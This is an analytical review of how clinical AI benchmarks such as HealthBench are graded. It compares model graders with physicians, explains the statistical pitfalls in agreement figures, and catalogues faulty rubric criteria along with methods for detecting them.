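*Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* covers 823 medical encounters, each with two clinician-written rubrics, and reports how similarly clinicians ranked the AI system's outputs. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, was between 0.38 and 0.43. If there were no ties, two clinicians would put a given pair of outputs in the same order about 70% of the time. These figures can't go in the table because they aren't comparable with 75.6% agreement on whether a response meets a criterion. Clinicians can agree on every criterion and still rank outputs differently if they weight the criteria differently.

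The closest available comparison between consensus and case-specific criteria comes from conversations that HealthBench and its Japanese adaptation share. On those conversations, HealthBench's physicians had a macro F1 of 0.728 on consensus criteria, and the Japanese physicians had 0.756 on case-specific criteria. The responses, language and physicians all differed, so the small gap means little, but it doesn't suggest that case-specific criteria are harder to judge consistently. Many HealthBench conversations already have both kinds of criteria, so a direct test would only require the same physicians to judge both on the same responses.

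## Comparing a model grader with physicians

Developers often defend a model grader by saying that it agrees with physicians as much as physicians agree with each other. But the same grader can seem better or worse than a physician depending on whose answers are used as the reference.

### How the reference changes the result

Suppose that every met/not-met question has a right answer, and that three physicians each give it 87% of the time, independently of one another. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong:

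$$0.87^2 + 0.13^2 \approx 0.774$$

The majority of the three is right when at least two of them are:

$$0.87^3 + 3 \times 0.87^2 \times 0.13 \approx 0.954$$

Now add a model grader that is also right 87% of the time, independently of the physicians. It matches the majority when both are right or both are wrong:

$$0.87 \times 0.954 + 0.13 \times 0.046 \approx 0.836$$

A grader that is exactly as accurate as a single physician can seem better than one if it is compared with the physicians' majority. The majority makes fewer errors than any of its members, so anyone will agree with it more often than with an individual physician. For example, a paper could truthfully report that physicians agree with each other on 77% of items and that such a grader agrees with their majority on 84%.

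The opposite mistake is to compare each physician with a majority that includes their own vote, which makes the physicians seem better than the grader. All three physicians agree on 66.1% of items, and two of the three form the majority on the rest, so a physician matches the majority 88.7% of the time on average.

| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| One physician with another | 77.4% |
| The grader with the majority of three physicians | 83.6% |
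| A physician with a majority that includes their own vote | 88.7% |

Everyone in this table is right 87% of the time. A worse grader could also appear as accurate as a physician. If it were right on only 80% of items, it would make about 50% more errors but still match the majority about 77% of the time, which is as often as two physicians agree with each other.

### A fair procedure

A fair comparison gives the grader and the physicians the same test:

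1. The physicians and the grader judge the same responses on the same criteria, with the same instructions. The physicians record their answers independently, before any discussion.
2. The researchers set one physician aside and build a reference from the others. They compare both that physician and the grader with this reference, using the same statistic.
3. They repeat this for each physician and average the results.
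4. They subtract the physicians' average from the grader's and calculate a confidence interval for the difference by resampling whole conversations.

In symbols, let $x_i$ be the answers of physician $i$, $g$ the grader's answers, $R_{-i}$ the reference built without physician $i$, and $M$ the agreement statistic. With $k$ physicians, the difference is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big[M(g, R_{-i}) - M(x_i, R_{-i})\Big]$$

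If two physicians judged each item, each one's judgment is the reference for the other's. If three did, each is compared with the other two, who will sometimes disagree, and a fourth physician can break the tie.

Pooling the grades of several models can cause the same problem. Borgohain and Mariathas cite research in which a jury of models reached a reliability of 0.47, compared with 0.43 between clinicians. A jury combines several opinions, so it is more naturally compared with a panel of clinicians than with a single clinician.

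Researchers should also decide in advance how far below physicians a grader may score. Hisada and colleagues set such a margin before choosing among nine graders for their Japanese benchmark. They counted a grader as no worse than the best one if the confidence interval for the difference in macro F1 stayed above −0.03. They didn't apply the margin to the comparison with physicians, but it would work as well there.

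### HealthBench: similar agreement, uncertain order

According to Borgohain and Mariathas, HealthBench reports a macro F1 of 0.709 between GPT-4.1 and physicians. The most comparable overall figure for physicians is 0.672, which *MeditronFO* reports for the full set of judgments, though HealthBench and *MeditronFO* may not have averaged in the same way. GPT-4.1's score also lies within the range of 0.57 to 0.73 for physicians across HealthBench's themes, but this shows little because an overall average will usually lie within a range across themes.

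Agnoli and colleagues made their own comparison before using GPT-4.1 to grade Google's AI summaries. On 3,000 randomly chosen cases, GPT-4.1 had a macro F1 of 0.707 with physicians, and physicians had 0.681 with each other. At HealthBench's usual rate of "met" answers, this gap of 0.026 means that GPT-4.1 matches a physician on about two more cases in every hundred than another physician does. Sampling error alone gives each figure a margin of roughly ±0.02, so the sample supports the claim that GPT-4.1 agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with each other, but it is weaker evidence that GPT-4.1 agrees with them better.

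Hisada and colleagues found the opposite order in a smaller sample. On 412 HealthBench cases from conversations that are also in their benchmark, graders working in English had a macro F1 of 0.667 to 0.674 with physicians, while physicians had 0.728 with each other. The margin around the physicians' figure would be about ±0.06 if all the cases were independent, but it is probably wider because they come from only 52 conversations. The result shows that how a grader ranks against physicians can change with the selection of cases, though it doesn't overturn the result from the larger sample.

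Even when the comparison is fair, a grader can agree with physicians more often than they agree with each other. If 60% of physicians would mark a criterion as met for a borderline reply, two physicians chosen at random will agree 52% of the time. A grader that marks it as met will agree with a random physician 60% of the time. Its agreement is higher because it consistently gives the more common answer, though its judgment may be no better than the physicians'.

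For the same reason, the ceiling that Borgohain and Mariathas describe is real but higher than physicians' agreement with each other. In the example with three physicians, a perfect grader would match an individual physician 87% of the time, ten percentage points more often than two physicians match each other. A developer who stops improving a grader once it agrees with physicians as often as they agree with each other could leave many avoidable errors in place.

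### A reference made by the physicians under comparison

The largest apparent advantage for model graders comes from the Japanese benchmark. Its best grader, the open model Qwen3.8-27B, had a macro F1 of 0.851 against an adjudicated reference of 997 judgments. The macro F1 between physicians was 0.756 on 911 judgments. All nine graders were above the physicians' figure, with the lowest at 0.795.

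These are different tests, as in the example where the grader was compared with a majority and the physicians were compared with each other. Hisada and colleagues acknowledge that adjudication removes some of the variation between individual physicians. Their comparisons of the physicians with the adjudicated reference gave 0.858 and 0.898, both higher than the best grader's 0.851.

That comparison favours the physicians, because the reference was built from their own answers. Suppose the final review kept every answer that the two physicians shared and sided with one of them whenever they differed. Each disagreement then counts as a match for one physician and a miss for the other. Their average agreement with the reference has to be

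$$75.6\% + \frac{24.4\%}{2} = 87.8\%$$

no matter who was right. The two published figures average 0.878. (Macro F1 and raw agreement nearly coincide here because about half the answers are "met".) The physicians' average against the reference therefore adds nothing to what their agreement with each other already showed.

The fair test would compare the grader with each physician's original answers. Hisada and colleagues don't report that figure for the Japanese criteria, but the published ones narrow it down. When two physicians split, the grader must agree with exactly one of them, so it matches a physician half the time on average. When they share an answer, matching them is the same as matching the reference. If $q$ is the grader's agreement with the reference on the shared answers, its average agreement with an individual physician is

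$$0.756\,q + 0.244 \times 0.5$$

Qwen matched the reference on about 85% of all judgments. It presumably did at least as well on the criteria physicians agreed about as on the disputed ones, which makes $q$ at least 0.85 and the average at least 76.5%. If it did no better than chance on the disputed criteria, $q$ is about 0.96 and the average is about 85%. So Qwen probably agreed with a physician at least as often as another physician did, but its lead could be from one to nearly ten percentage points.

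### Two Chinese benchmarks with better comparisons

Zhao and colleagues nearly follow the fair procedure. Their automated grader had a macro F1 of 0.930 against the majority judgment of three physicians. They also compared each physician with the other two, with a fourth settling disagreements, and the physicians' average score was 0.904.

These references should be about equally reliable, because two physicians with a third to break ties always give the same answer as a majority vote of the three. If the fourth physician was as accurate as the others, the grader and the physicians were both compared with the equivalent of a majority vote of three. No physician's own vote counted in the reference used to score them. The number of physicians in the reference therefore doesn't explain the grader's lead of 0.026, although the fourth physician may have been more careful than the others when deciding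 disputed cases.

The grader's raw agreement was 94.5% and the physicians' was 92.3%, a difference of about 28 of the 1,296 judgments. The confidence intervals for the two macro F1 scores overlap slightly (0.915 to 0.945 for the grader and 0.888 to 0.919 for the physicians), and Zhao and colleagues don't give a confidence interval for the difference. The grader's lead also varies by type of criterion.

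| What the criterion checks | Grader, macro F1 | Physicians, mean macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying abnormal results | 0.912 | 0.873 |
| Calculating an index or score | 0.968 | 0.962 |
| Stating the relevant rule and its source | 0.902 | 0.871 |
| Applying the evidence to the patient | 0.848 | 0.801 |
| Recommending next steps | 0.873 | 0.809 |
| Committing a listed safety error | 0.906 | 0.930 |

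The grader did worse than the physicians only on safety errors. These matter most to the score because a response with any safety-critical error earns no points for the item. The physicians found only about 18 errors in 297 judgments, so the interval around the grader's figure is wide, from 0.825 to 0.970, and includes the physicians' average. Zhao and colleagues warn against treating the grader's higher figures for stating and applying evidence as an advantage of automated grading, since physicians found those criteria ambiguous.

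All of the judgments concern one model's responses to real laboratory reports. The benchmark also has 852 standardized scenarios, which supply 48.9% of the available points, but nobody compared the grader with physicians on those.

Zheng and colleagues compared each grader with two separate groups of physicians who had judged the same responses. They calculated the physicians' own figure by comparing one group with the other, so graders and physicians were measured against a similar reference.

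| Grader | Macro F1 with the first group | Macro F1 with the second group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.779 | 0.738 | 0.759 |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 0.782 | 0.771 | 0.777 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on physicians' judgments | 0.844 | 0.808 | 0.826 |
| The other group of physicians | | | 0.772 |

GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-8B, a small open model, both scored close to the physicians' 0.772. Training Qwen3-8B on physicians' judgments raised its score to 0.826, well above the physicians' score.

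Zheng and colleagues trained the grader on answers from 12 models and tested it on answers from 11 others to see whether it could handle unfamiliar responses. They don't say that the cases also differed. Each group of physicians judged answers from 23 models to the same 250 cases, and the 12 training models and 11 test models add up to 23, so the training and test answers probably came from the same cases and used the same criteria. The grader could then have learned how these physicians read each criterion, for example whether they accept a general warning where the text asks for a specific one. That is useful for grading a new model on the same benchmark, but a study would have to hold out whole cases to show that the grader would do as well with criteria it had never seen.

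### Strict graders

A model grader can agree with physicians about as often as physicians agree with each other and still give much lower scores. In the ClinConsensus data, GPT-5.1 marked 36.9% of criteria as met, while the two groups of physicians marked 51.0% and 54.3%. From these rates and the macro F1 figures, one can estimate which rater gave credit when two raters disagreed.

| Raters compared | Both give the same answer | Only the first marks it as met | Only the second marks it as met |
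|---|---|---|---|
| First and second group of physicians | 77% | 10% | 13% |
| GPT-5.1 and the first group | 78% | 4% | 18% |
| GPT-5.1 and the second group | 74% | 4% | 22% |

GPT-5.1 agreed with the first group of physicians about as often as the second group did. The physicians' disagreements went in both directions, so they partly cancel out in an average score. But in more than four out of five of GPT-5.1's disagreements, it withheld credit that the physicians had given, which made its scores 14 to 17 percentage points too low by the physicians' standard.

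This also affects how ClinConsensus calculates its main score. A response earns nothing unless it meets at least 10 of its 30 criteria, a threshold that Zheng and colleagues took from physicians' written answers, which met 10.19 criteria on average. Other physicians graded those answers, but GPT-5.1 grades the models' responses. If it credits four or five fewer criteria than a physician would, a response that physicians would credit with 13 can score zero. Zheng and colleagues chose GPT-5.1 partly because its strictness makes the scores conservative, but that strictness also makes the threshold harder to meet than it was when physicians did the grading.

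A strict grader would leave the ranking of models unchanged if it were equally strict with all of them. Zheng and colleagues ranked the 11 models by the share of criteria each met, once with GPT-5.1 as the grader and once with the trained Qwen grader. GPT-5.1 gave every model a lower share, and the two rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.636. With no ties, that means the graders ordered 10 of the 55 pairs of models differently. GPT-5.2 came first under both graders, so the choice of grader mattered more for models with similar scores.

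Other benchmarks show the same tendency. For MedRealMM, Zhou and colleagues had a panel of physicians and three model graders judge Claude Opus 4.7's responses to 200 cases. The panel's average score was 59.5 out of 100, while the graders' scores were between 49.3 and 52.7. All three graders agreed with the panel less on positive criteria than on negative ones. Zhou and colleagues infer that physicians give credit for desirable content more readily than the graders do. Part of this difference in agreement may be due to their use of AC1, a measure that tends to be high when one answer is rare.

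In the Japanese study, all nine model graders gave lower scores than the adjudicated reference, by an average of 0.05 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.22 for GPT-6.1-Sol on a scale where 1 is full marks. On individual criteria, GPT-6.1-Sol's macro F1 of 0.795 was higher than the 0.756 between physicians. But its response scores, the kind a benchmark publishes, typically differed from the reference by 0.261, more than the 0.235 between two physicians.

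When Qwen3.8-27B reasoned before grading, its macro F1 fell from 0.851 to 0.820 at one reasoning setting and 0.825 at another. It also graded more strictly.

### Why "strict" can mean lenient

The grader's strictness may come partly from its instructions. The HealthBench and ClinConsensus grading prompts instruct the grader to answer "not met" if any part of a criterion is missing, apart from items listed only as examples. The ibuprofen criterion in the ankle case requires questions about stomach ulcers, kidney disease and blood thinners. A reply that includes only two of these fails under this rule, but a physician might think two is enough. If the physicians haven't received the same rule, the comparison measures a difference in instructions as well as in judgment.

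A grader's reluctance to answer "met" also lowers scores on positive criteria but raises them on negative ones. Suppose the ankle reply says to avoid ibuprofen "unless your stomach, kidneys and other medicines are fine" and adds that "there's no need to stay off the foot". A grader that counts only explicit statements might find that the reply neither asks the required questions nor encourages gentle walking. It would then withhold the 5 points for the questions but also not apply the 6-point penalty for walking. The reply would score one point higher than with a more generous grader, even though the first grader would usually be called stricter.

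In the larger of two checks in *NPCBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark on cancer of the upper throat, physicians judged 1,013 criteria for responses by nine models to six cases. The main grader, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the physicians on 70.5% of the criteria. It agreed on 85.8% of those the physicians considered not met, but only 51.8% of those they considered met. These figures imply that the physicians marked about 45% of the criteria as met and the grader about 31%.

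Wang and colleagues point out that a response loses credit when the grader misses a satisfied requirement, but avoids a deduction when the grader misses an error. NPCBench has 1,069 positive criteria and 657 negative ones, so a grader that rarely marks criteria as "met" could be missing errors as well as good advice. The 51.8% combines both kinds of criteria and doesn't show how many errors the grader missed, which is another reason to report the two kinds separately.

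The same study shows that choosing a grader from one small sample is risky. In the first check, of 548 judgments, GPT-OSS-120B had the highest agreement of four graders, at 81.4%. In the larger check it had the lowest, while the other three ranged from 76.9% to 77.8%. The larger sample still contained only six cases, so its ranking may not be final either.

### The same verdict for different reasons

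Two raters who both say "not met" may have noticed different things. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined a broader judgment, whether a chatbot's reply to a patient was complete. The researchers gave three models rubrics at three levels of detail and compared the models' judgments with two sets of clinicians' judgments.

When a model and a clinician both rated a reply incomplete, they cited the same main omission in only 24.6% of pairs and entirely different concerns in 30.2%. An agreement figure would count a pair as agreeing even if the clinician rated the ankle reply incomplete because it never mentions tenderness over the bone and the model did so because it doesn't explain how to wrap the ankle.

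The models weren't good at telling incomplete replies from complete ones. Their AUCs ranged from 0.49 to 0.66, where guessing gives 0.5. Clinicians using the models would still have had to read more than 90% of all replies to catch 90% of the incomplete ones. More detailed rubrics and worked examples changed how often the models labeled replies incomplete but didn't make them better at telling the two apart.

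Accidental matches are less likely with narrow criteria, such as the one about four steps, because there are few reasons to mark such criteria as not met. Researchers can check for these matches by asking physicians and the grader to quote the words that decided each judgment, or to name what was missing, and comparing those reasons on a sample.

### What parity means

If a fair comparison finds parity, replacing one physician with the grader wouldn't noticeably change how often two raters agree on similar responses and criteria. That is useful to a developer who would otherwise pay one physician to grade each response. Parity doesn't show that the grader can replace a panel, because a panel's combined answer is more reliable than any one member's.

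It also does not show that the grader's errors are as harmless as a physician's. When many physicians share the grading, the strict and lenient ones largely balance out. In HealthBench, a typical physician's rate of "met" answers differs from the average by about 7 percentage points. If 50 such physicians each graded an equal share of the responses, their differences would typically shift the overall rate by about $7/\sqrt{50}$, or 1 point. If a single grader is 14 points too strict, having it grade more responses does not reduce that error.

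Running the same grader again helps little, because it mostly repeats its answers. In the Japanese study, three runs of Qwen3.8-27B agreed with one another on 92% to 94% of items. Adding graders from other companies helps only if they make different errors. The MedRealMM comparison used graders from Google, OpenAI and Moonshot AI. Their AC1 was 0.87 to 0.89 with each other but only 0.81 to 0.83 with the physicians, and all three gave lower scores than the panel. This suggests that the graders differ from the physicians in some of the same ways. Zhou and colleagues consider the two sets of figures comparable and take this as support for automated grading. However, the study has no figure for agreement between individual physicians, so it can't show that the graders agree with physicians as well as physicians agree with each other.

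Physicians and graders can also make the same mistakes, and then agreement rises as accuracy falls. Return to the physicians and the grader who are each right 87% of the time, and suppose that 10% of the items contain a convincing error, such as an outdated dose, that fools all of them. On the other 90% they judge as before. Any two of them now agree on

$$0.10 + 0.90 \times 0.774 \approx 0.80$$

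of the items, up from 77%. Each is right on only 0.90 × 0.87, or 78%, down from 87%. The grader is still exactly at parity with the physicians, and no comparison among their answers would reveal the shared error. Finding it would take evidence from outside the group, such as a current guideline or what happened to patients who received that dose.

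## Finding faulty criteria that agreement figures miss

Two physicians can agree on whether each reply meets a criterion and still penalise the good replies if the criterion has the wrong sign. In HealthBench, one criterion for a conversation about a patient with severe chest pain and falling blood pressure deducts 8 points when a reply explains what to do as the emergency services arrive, such as following the dispatcher's instructions and staying on the line. Any competent grader will say that a good reply meets this criterion. HealthBench's grading prompt also tells the model grader to judge only whether a criterion is met, not whether meeting it is good, so a grader that follows the prompt will penalise this good advice every time.

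Hisada and colleagues found this criterion while adapting HealthBench conversations for Japan, and changed its score from −8 to +8. They attribute over a third of the problems they corrected to the original HealthBench rubrics. Their 79 cases weren't a random sample, so that share may not hold for the other conversations, but the examples show what kinds of fault to look for.

### Contradictions, duplicates and unfinished sentences

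Some faults are clear from reading the criteria alone. One criterion reads, in full, "Uses heavily technical terms like." Another gives 10 points to a reply that "incorrectly" states that an unknown herbal mix can't definitely cure migraines, although that statement is correct.

Duplicate criteria are harder to notice. In a rubric about leg cramps, two criteria add 9 and 10 points for advising the user to seek care in certain circumstances, and two others subtract 9 and 10 points for failing to give the same advice. A reply that omits all of this advice misses out on 19 points and loses another 19. Duplicates can also inflate measured agreement, because two graders who agree on one criterion will nearly always agree on its duplicate, and the study counts both.

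The most serious contradictions come from a conversation with a breastfeeding mother who takes sertraline, an antidepressant, for postpartum depression. She asks when to take her dose so that she feels less groggy. The rubric has 21 criteria, including these five:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Suggests splitting or skipping a dose if fatigue is building up | +7 |
| Recommends a change such as skipping or splitting a dose without advising her to consult her psychiatrist first | −10 |
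| Suggests that changes to the schedule always require seeing a healthcare provider first | −8 |
| Suggests caffeine to counteract drowsiness | +5 |
| Recommends more caffeine while breastfeeding | −9 |

A reply that only suggests skipping a dose earns 7 points and loses 10. If it adds that she must always see a provider first, it loses 8 points instead of 10. To earn the 7 points without a penalty, it has to recommend asking the psychiatrist but not say that this is always necessary. A reply that suggests drinking more coffee earns 5 points and loses 9.

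Hisada and colleagues trace the conflict to merging several physicians' rubrics. One physician may have been thinking of a patient who skips doses and relapses, and another of a tired mother who will give up the drug altogether unless someone offers her some flexibility. Each writes a sensible criterion and assigns it points without seeing the other's. If the lists are combined without being reconciled, the same advice both earns and loses points. Physicians who approve criteria one at a time can easily approve two that contradict each other. Reviewing the 21 criteria individually takes 21 judgments, but comparing all the pairs takes 210.

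GPT-5.5 flagged the conflict when it drafted the Japanese version, but the contradiction over doses was still there when the two reviewers read it. One asked to change the +7 to a penalty, and the other limited the caffeine penalty to excessive amounts. In the final version, a response loses 10 points for suggesting split doses, and a caffeine criterion includes the explanation that two or three cups of coffee a day have little effect on breast milk. Across the project, the drafting model could detect internal inconsistencies, but only physicians caught redundant or over-specific criteria.

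A simple way to find many of these errors is to have a physician write the best reply they can and a grader score it against the rubric. If the reply loses points, either the reply or the rubric contains a mistake, and someone can check which. This test would probably have caught the reversed sign in the chest-pain rubric on the first attempt. It won't find duplicate criteria, because an excellent reply gets full marks with or without them.

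### Criteria that are right in another country

A criterion that is correct where its author practises can also be wrong elsewhere. Another HealthBench conversation about chest pain was originally in Brazilian Portuguese, and one of its criteria gives 9 points for telling the user to call Brazil's emergency numbers. The Japanese translation of the criterion kept those numbers. Eighteen models answered the Japanese version three times each, and none of the 54 responses met the criterion. Hisada and colleagues then changed the numbers to Japan's 119, and 48 of the same responses met it. The other six advised calling an ambulance or going to an emergency department but didn't give the number.

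Graders would easily have agreed that a response telling someone in Japan to call 119 fails to mention a Brazilian number. Agreement could be 100%, with kappa undefined because every answer is the same. One response by Claude Opus 5.5, which told the user to call 119 and not to drive, scored 0.51 on the translated rubric and 0.84 on the localised one, although only four of the 25 verdicts had changed.

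To measure the problem more widely, Hisada and colleagues had the same model grade the same responses under both rubrics for the 44 cases whose conversations were identical in both versions. Some verdicts change whenever a model grades the same responses twice, so they used criteria with unchanged text as a baseline.

| Criteria | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Identical text, graded again | 7.3% |
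| All modified criteria | 17.7% |
| Modified only by a fresh translation | 10.7% |
| Adapted to Japanese practice | 25.5% |
| Changed in the later reviews | 28.3% |

Comparing 17.7% with 7.3% shows that the modifications mattered, but these included stylistic changes and repairs to the original rubrics as well as local adaptations. The figure for fresh translations is a better baseline for the effect of local practice because it also reflects rewording. Adapted criteria changed verdicts about 15 percentage points more often than fresh translations did. This doesn't prove the new verdicts were right, because physicians graded responses only under the localised rubric.

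The average score hid most of this. In these 44 cases it rose by only 0.018 on a 0-to-1 scale, partly because newly credited advice and removed penalties in one place offset lost credit in another. Across all 79 cases, the two versions' rankings of the 18 models had a Kendall's tau of 0.817, meaning about 14 of the 153 pairs of models changed order. A developer who looked only at the ranking might conclude that translation was enough.

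Replacing foreign names isn't always enough. In a pilot case about an Italian cough syrup, substituting a Japanese product would have made the criteria penalise a true statement, because the two products have different ingredients. If almost no model meets a criterion, it may test something difficult, but it may also be faulty, for example because it requires a phone number that doesn't work.

### Several requirements in one criterion

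A criterion can also be faulty in how it awards points. The ibuprofen criterion in the ankle case gives 5 points for three questions, on ulcers, kidney disease and blood thinners. Its author could have required all three, accepted any one of them, or written three separate criteria worth a third of the points each.

| Questions the reply asks | All three required | Any one accepted | Three separate criteria |
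|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 0 | 5 | 1.67 |
| Two | 0 | 5 | 3.33 |
| Three | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Physicians could agree perfectly on which questions a reply asks, and its score would still depend on this choice.

Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, tested how much the format of criteria matters in HealthBench Professional, where criteria often include the phrase "at least one of the following" or "all of the following". They split each such criterion into separate ones, divided its points equally among them, and had the same grader judge the same responses again. If the format matters, splitting an "all" criterion should raise scores, because partial credit becomes possible, and splitting an "at least one" criterion should lower them. For penalties, the directions reverse. If the grader had instead become more lenient, scores would rise in both cases.

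The scores changed as predicted. In conversations that contained a split criterion, splitting the "at least one" type lowered scores by 8.4 percentage points when Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote and graded the responses, and by 15.9 points when GPT-5.4 graded the same responses. Splitting the "all" type raised scores by 18.9 points. For 52 of 219 "at least one" criteria, the response had satisfied exactly one option, so it received full credit before the split and half or less afterwards.

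The effect on the whole benchmark was smaller. When Dixit and Hosseini split both types and compared six models using two common graders, every model's average fell by 0.6 to 2.9 points, but the ranking stayed the same under both graders. When they added a seventh model on a smaller set of conversations, two models 0.3 points apart swapped places under one grader. On MentalHealthBench, where 53% of the "at least one" criteria were penalties, splitting mostly raised scores.

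Dixit and Hosseini advise benchmark authors to write combined requirements as separate criteria. That makes sense for the three questions about ibuprofen, because each protects a different group of patients. It would be a mistake for a criterion that accepts either calling an ambulance or going straight to an emergency department, since a reply that recommends only one of them may be complete. The experiment shows that the scoring rule changes the result, but they acknowledge that deciding which rule better reflects quality takes clinical judgment.

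A stable ranking is also less reassuring when the rubric is used as a training reward. If a criterion gives full marks for asking one safety question, it gives a model no further reward for asking the other two, whatever the model's rank.

### Asking models to find the faults

Dixit and Hosseini also asked five language models to look for faults directly. They applied RIFT, a general classification of the ways rubrics fail, to the 1,135 criteria and 525 conversations of HealthBench Professional. The table lists the faults that at least three of the five models identified.

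| Fault | Share flagged by a majority |
|---|---|
| Wrong aim, false assumption or needlessly narrow requirement | 55.9% of criteria |
| Factual claim without enough basis for checking it | 20.6% of criteria |
| Subjective wording without a clear standard | 16.4% of criteria |
| Several requirements combined in one | 11.3% of criteria |
| Something the prompt calls for is missing from the rubric | 89.1% of conversations |

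No physician labelled the faults, so these figures are not defect rates. RIFT's category of narrow or misaligned requirements covers things the user didn't ask for, which medical advice often has to include. The man with the ankle problem didn't ask about his kidneys, so a model might flag the ibuprofen criterion even though both physicians endorsed it.

The five models also disagreed about where the faults were. The average kappa between pairs of models ranged from 0.08 to 0.30, depending on the type of fault. When models graded responses, kappa on whether a criterion was met ranged from 0.74 to 0.88. A benchmark that published only the grading figures would seem to have a very reliable rubric, even though the models agreed little on which criteria were sound. A majority vote can't fix that disagreement. The share of rubrics flagged as open to gaming, another of RIFT's categories, ranged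 from 1.6% to 41.9% depending on the model. Models are therefore more useful for giving physicians a list of criteria to check than for estimating how many are bad.

### Errors that no criterion covers

A rubric can miss a dangerous mistake even when all its criteria are sound. Suppose the ankle reply had recommended 4,000 mg of ibuprofen at a time instead of 400 mg. None of the four criteria mentions the dose, so the reply would still score 11 out of 16. Two physicians who applied the rubric exactly would still agree on all four verdicts.

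Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, tested for faulty criteria by inserting known errors into responses. They started with answers from OpenAI's o3 and defined 13 types of clinical error, including wrong doses, missed contraindications and advice to wait when a patient needs urgent care. If two models agreed that a type of error could apply to an answer, another model that had not seen the rubric inserted one error and left the rest of the answer largely unchanged. After automated checks, a grader scored the original and altered answers separately on the benchmark's criteria.

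Twelve reviewers, only five of them qualified doctors, assessed the errors. The others were four medical students, two physiotherapists and a pharmacist. For each of 117 pairs of answers, two reviewers independently judged whether the error could change the patient's diagnosis or management. They said it could in 80.3% of the 234 reviews, and the two reviewers agreed on 69.2% of the pairs.

That agreement is hardly better than chance, since two people who each said yes to a random 80.3% of pairs would agree on 68.4% of them. But the overall figure combines very different kinds of errors. Reviewers said yes in all 54 reviews of wrong doses, wrong numerical thresholds and advice to wait when care was urgent. For invented evidence, they said yes in half of the reviews, and the two reviewers agreed on only two of the nine pairs. In one pair they disagreed on, the altered answer attached a fictitious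 registry study to a correct statistic about hair transplants. A physiotherapist thought this wouldn't change the patient's management, while a doctor thought it could persuade someone to have the operation.

Every pair contained an inserted error with the altered words highlighted, so we can't tell from the review how often the same people would have objected to a harmless edit. The unanimous answers about doses and thresholds are still convincing, because a large enough overdose clearly matters even without harmless edits for comparison.

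On all three benchmarks that Farrow and colleagues tested, the rubrics most often gave the original and the altered answer the same score. They counted each pair as 1 if the original scored higher, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the altered answer scored higher, then took the average. A rubric that detected nothing would average 0.5. HealthBench averaged 0.599, which means that the share of pairs in which the original scored higher was only about 20 percentage points larger than the share in which the altered answer did. HealthBench Professional was close to 0.5. It has about two criteria per conversation, compared with more than 11 in the HealthBench sample, so its criteria are less likely to cover the fact that changed.

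Rubrics detected some kinds of error much better than others. On HealthBench, the original answer won a majority of pairs for only three of the 13 types of error. Rubrics often covered mistakes that an author could foresee, such as choosing the wrong treatment or failing to send someone to hospital. The reviewers had agreed unanimously that wrong doses and thresholds mattered, but rubrics were poor at detecting them because an author can't predict which numbers in a reply will be wrong.

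A general criterion doesn't solve this, because the grader must already know the right dose to apply it. The sentence "The response has no factually incorrect information" appears in eight of the 79 HealthBench cases that Hisada and colleagues adapted, and one of their reviewers called it impossible to judge. Farrow and colleagues found that general criteria did little to separate the original answers from the altered ones, averaging 0.54 against 0.61 for question-specific criteria.

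A separate experiment supports the same explanation. Farrow and colleagues tested detailed rubrics on difficult questions with known correct and incorrect answers, then removed every criterion that checked a specific fact. The average fell from 0.792 to 0.662, and ties rose from 3.6% to 39% of pairs.

A tie doesn't always mean the rubric is bad. Twelve criteria can't list everything that could go wrong in a long answer, and the grader sometimes overlooks an error that a criterion covers. The o3 answers may also have contained errors that no one checked for, and inserted errors may be easier or harder to notice than those models make naturally. Still, the results show that a reply can meet every criterion and contain a serious error.

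Farrow and colleagues tried two ways to catch more of the errors. First, they added a criterion for each of the 13 types. The grader then detected 90.6% of the invented evidence and 61.8% of the wrong treatments, but it had been told what to look for. It also flagged real studies as invented, particularly those published after its training data ended.

Second, they checked individual claims against web search results. Among 380 pairs that the rubric had scored as ties, this check flagged the inserted error in about 78%. It also found at least one unsupported claim in 55.3% of the original answers. Some of those claims may be real errors, but nobody knows how many without an independent check. Physicians can use a search like this to choose which claims to review, but it isn't reliable enough to deduct points automatically.

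### Guidelines instead of expert opinion

All of these methods still rely at some point on someone's view of what good care is. Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks* that HealthBench gives expert opinion too much weight, since rubrics based on it can preserve a physician's idiosyncrasies and regional habits. They think the harm is greatest in poorer countries, because HealthBench has little on neglected tropical diseases and may conflict with local guidelines. They propose linking each criterion to a specific version of a clinical guideline and giving more weight to criteria with stronger evidence, with exceptions where local circumstances require them.

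Linking criteria to current guidelines could expose a mistake that a whole panel shares, such as the outdated advice to rest a mild sprain, but this is untested. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), Mutisya and colleagues drew on Kenyan, South African and World Health Organization guidelines but didn't run an evaluation.

Guidelines also differ between countries. Hisada and colleagues had to replace American blood-pressure categories with Japanese ones, so a criterion linked to an American guideline would have looked well supported but been wrong for Japan. The Japanese rubrics will also go out of date, because they depend on hypertension guidelines from 2025 and a vaccination policy for the 2026 financial year, both of which will eventually change.

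Guidelines do not cover every patient. *Position*, the paper that compared HealthBench Professional with medical guidelines, found no guideline for 67 of the 985 clinical criteria and no consensus on another nine. *Position* also argues that guidelines are summaries written by people, which can hide uncertainty and differences between patients, and that benchmarks should make more use of patients' outcomes after treatment.

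Building a benchmark entirely from guidelines can make the gap harder to see. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) generated the 92 questions and 1,691 criteria in *GAPS* from an American lung cancer guideline and related evidence, and left out invented cases that the evidence didn't support. Only seven questions concerned decisions that the evidence partly supported. GPT-5 averaged 0.45 on those seven, compared with 0.72 on factual questions. Leaving out unsupported cases makes the criteria easier to defend but removes situations in which a physician might most want to know how a model behaves.

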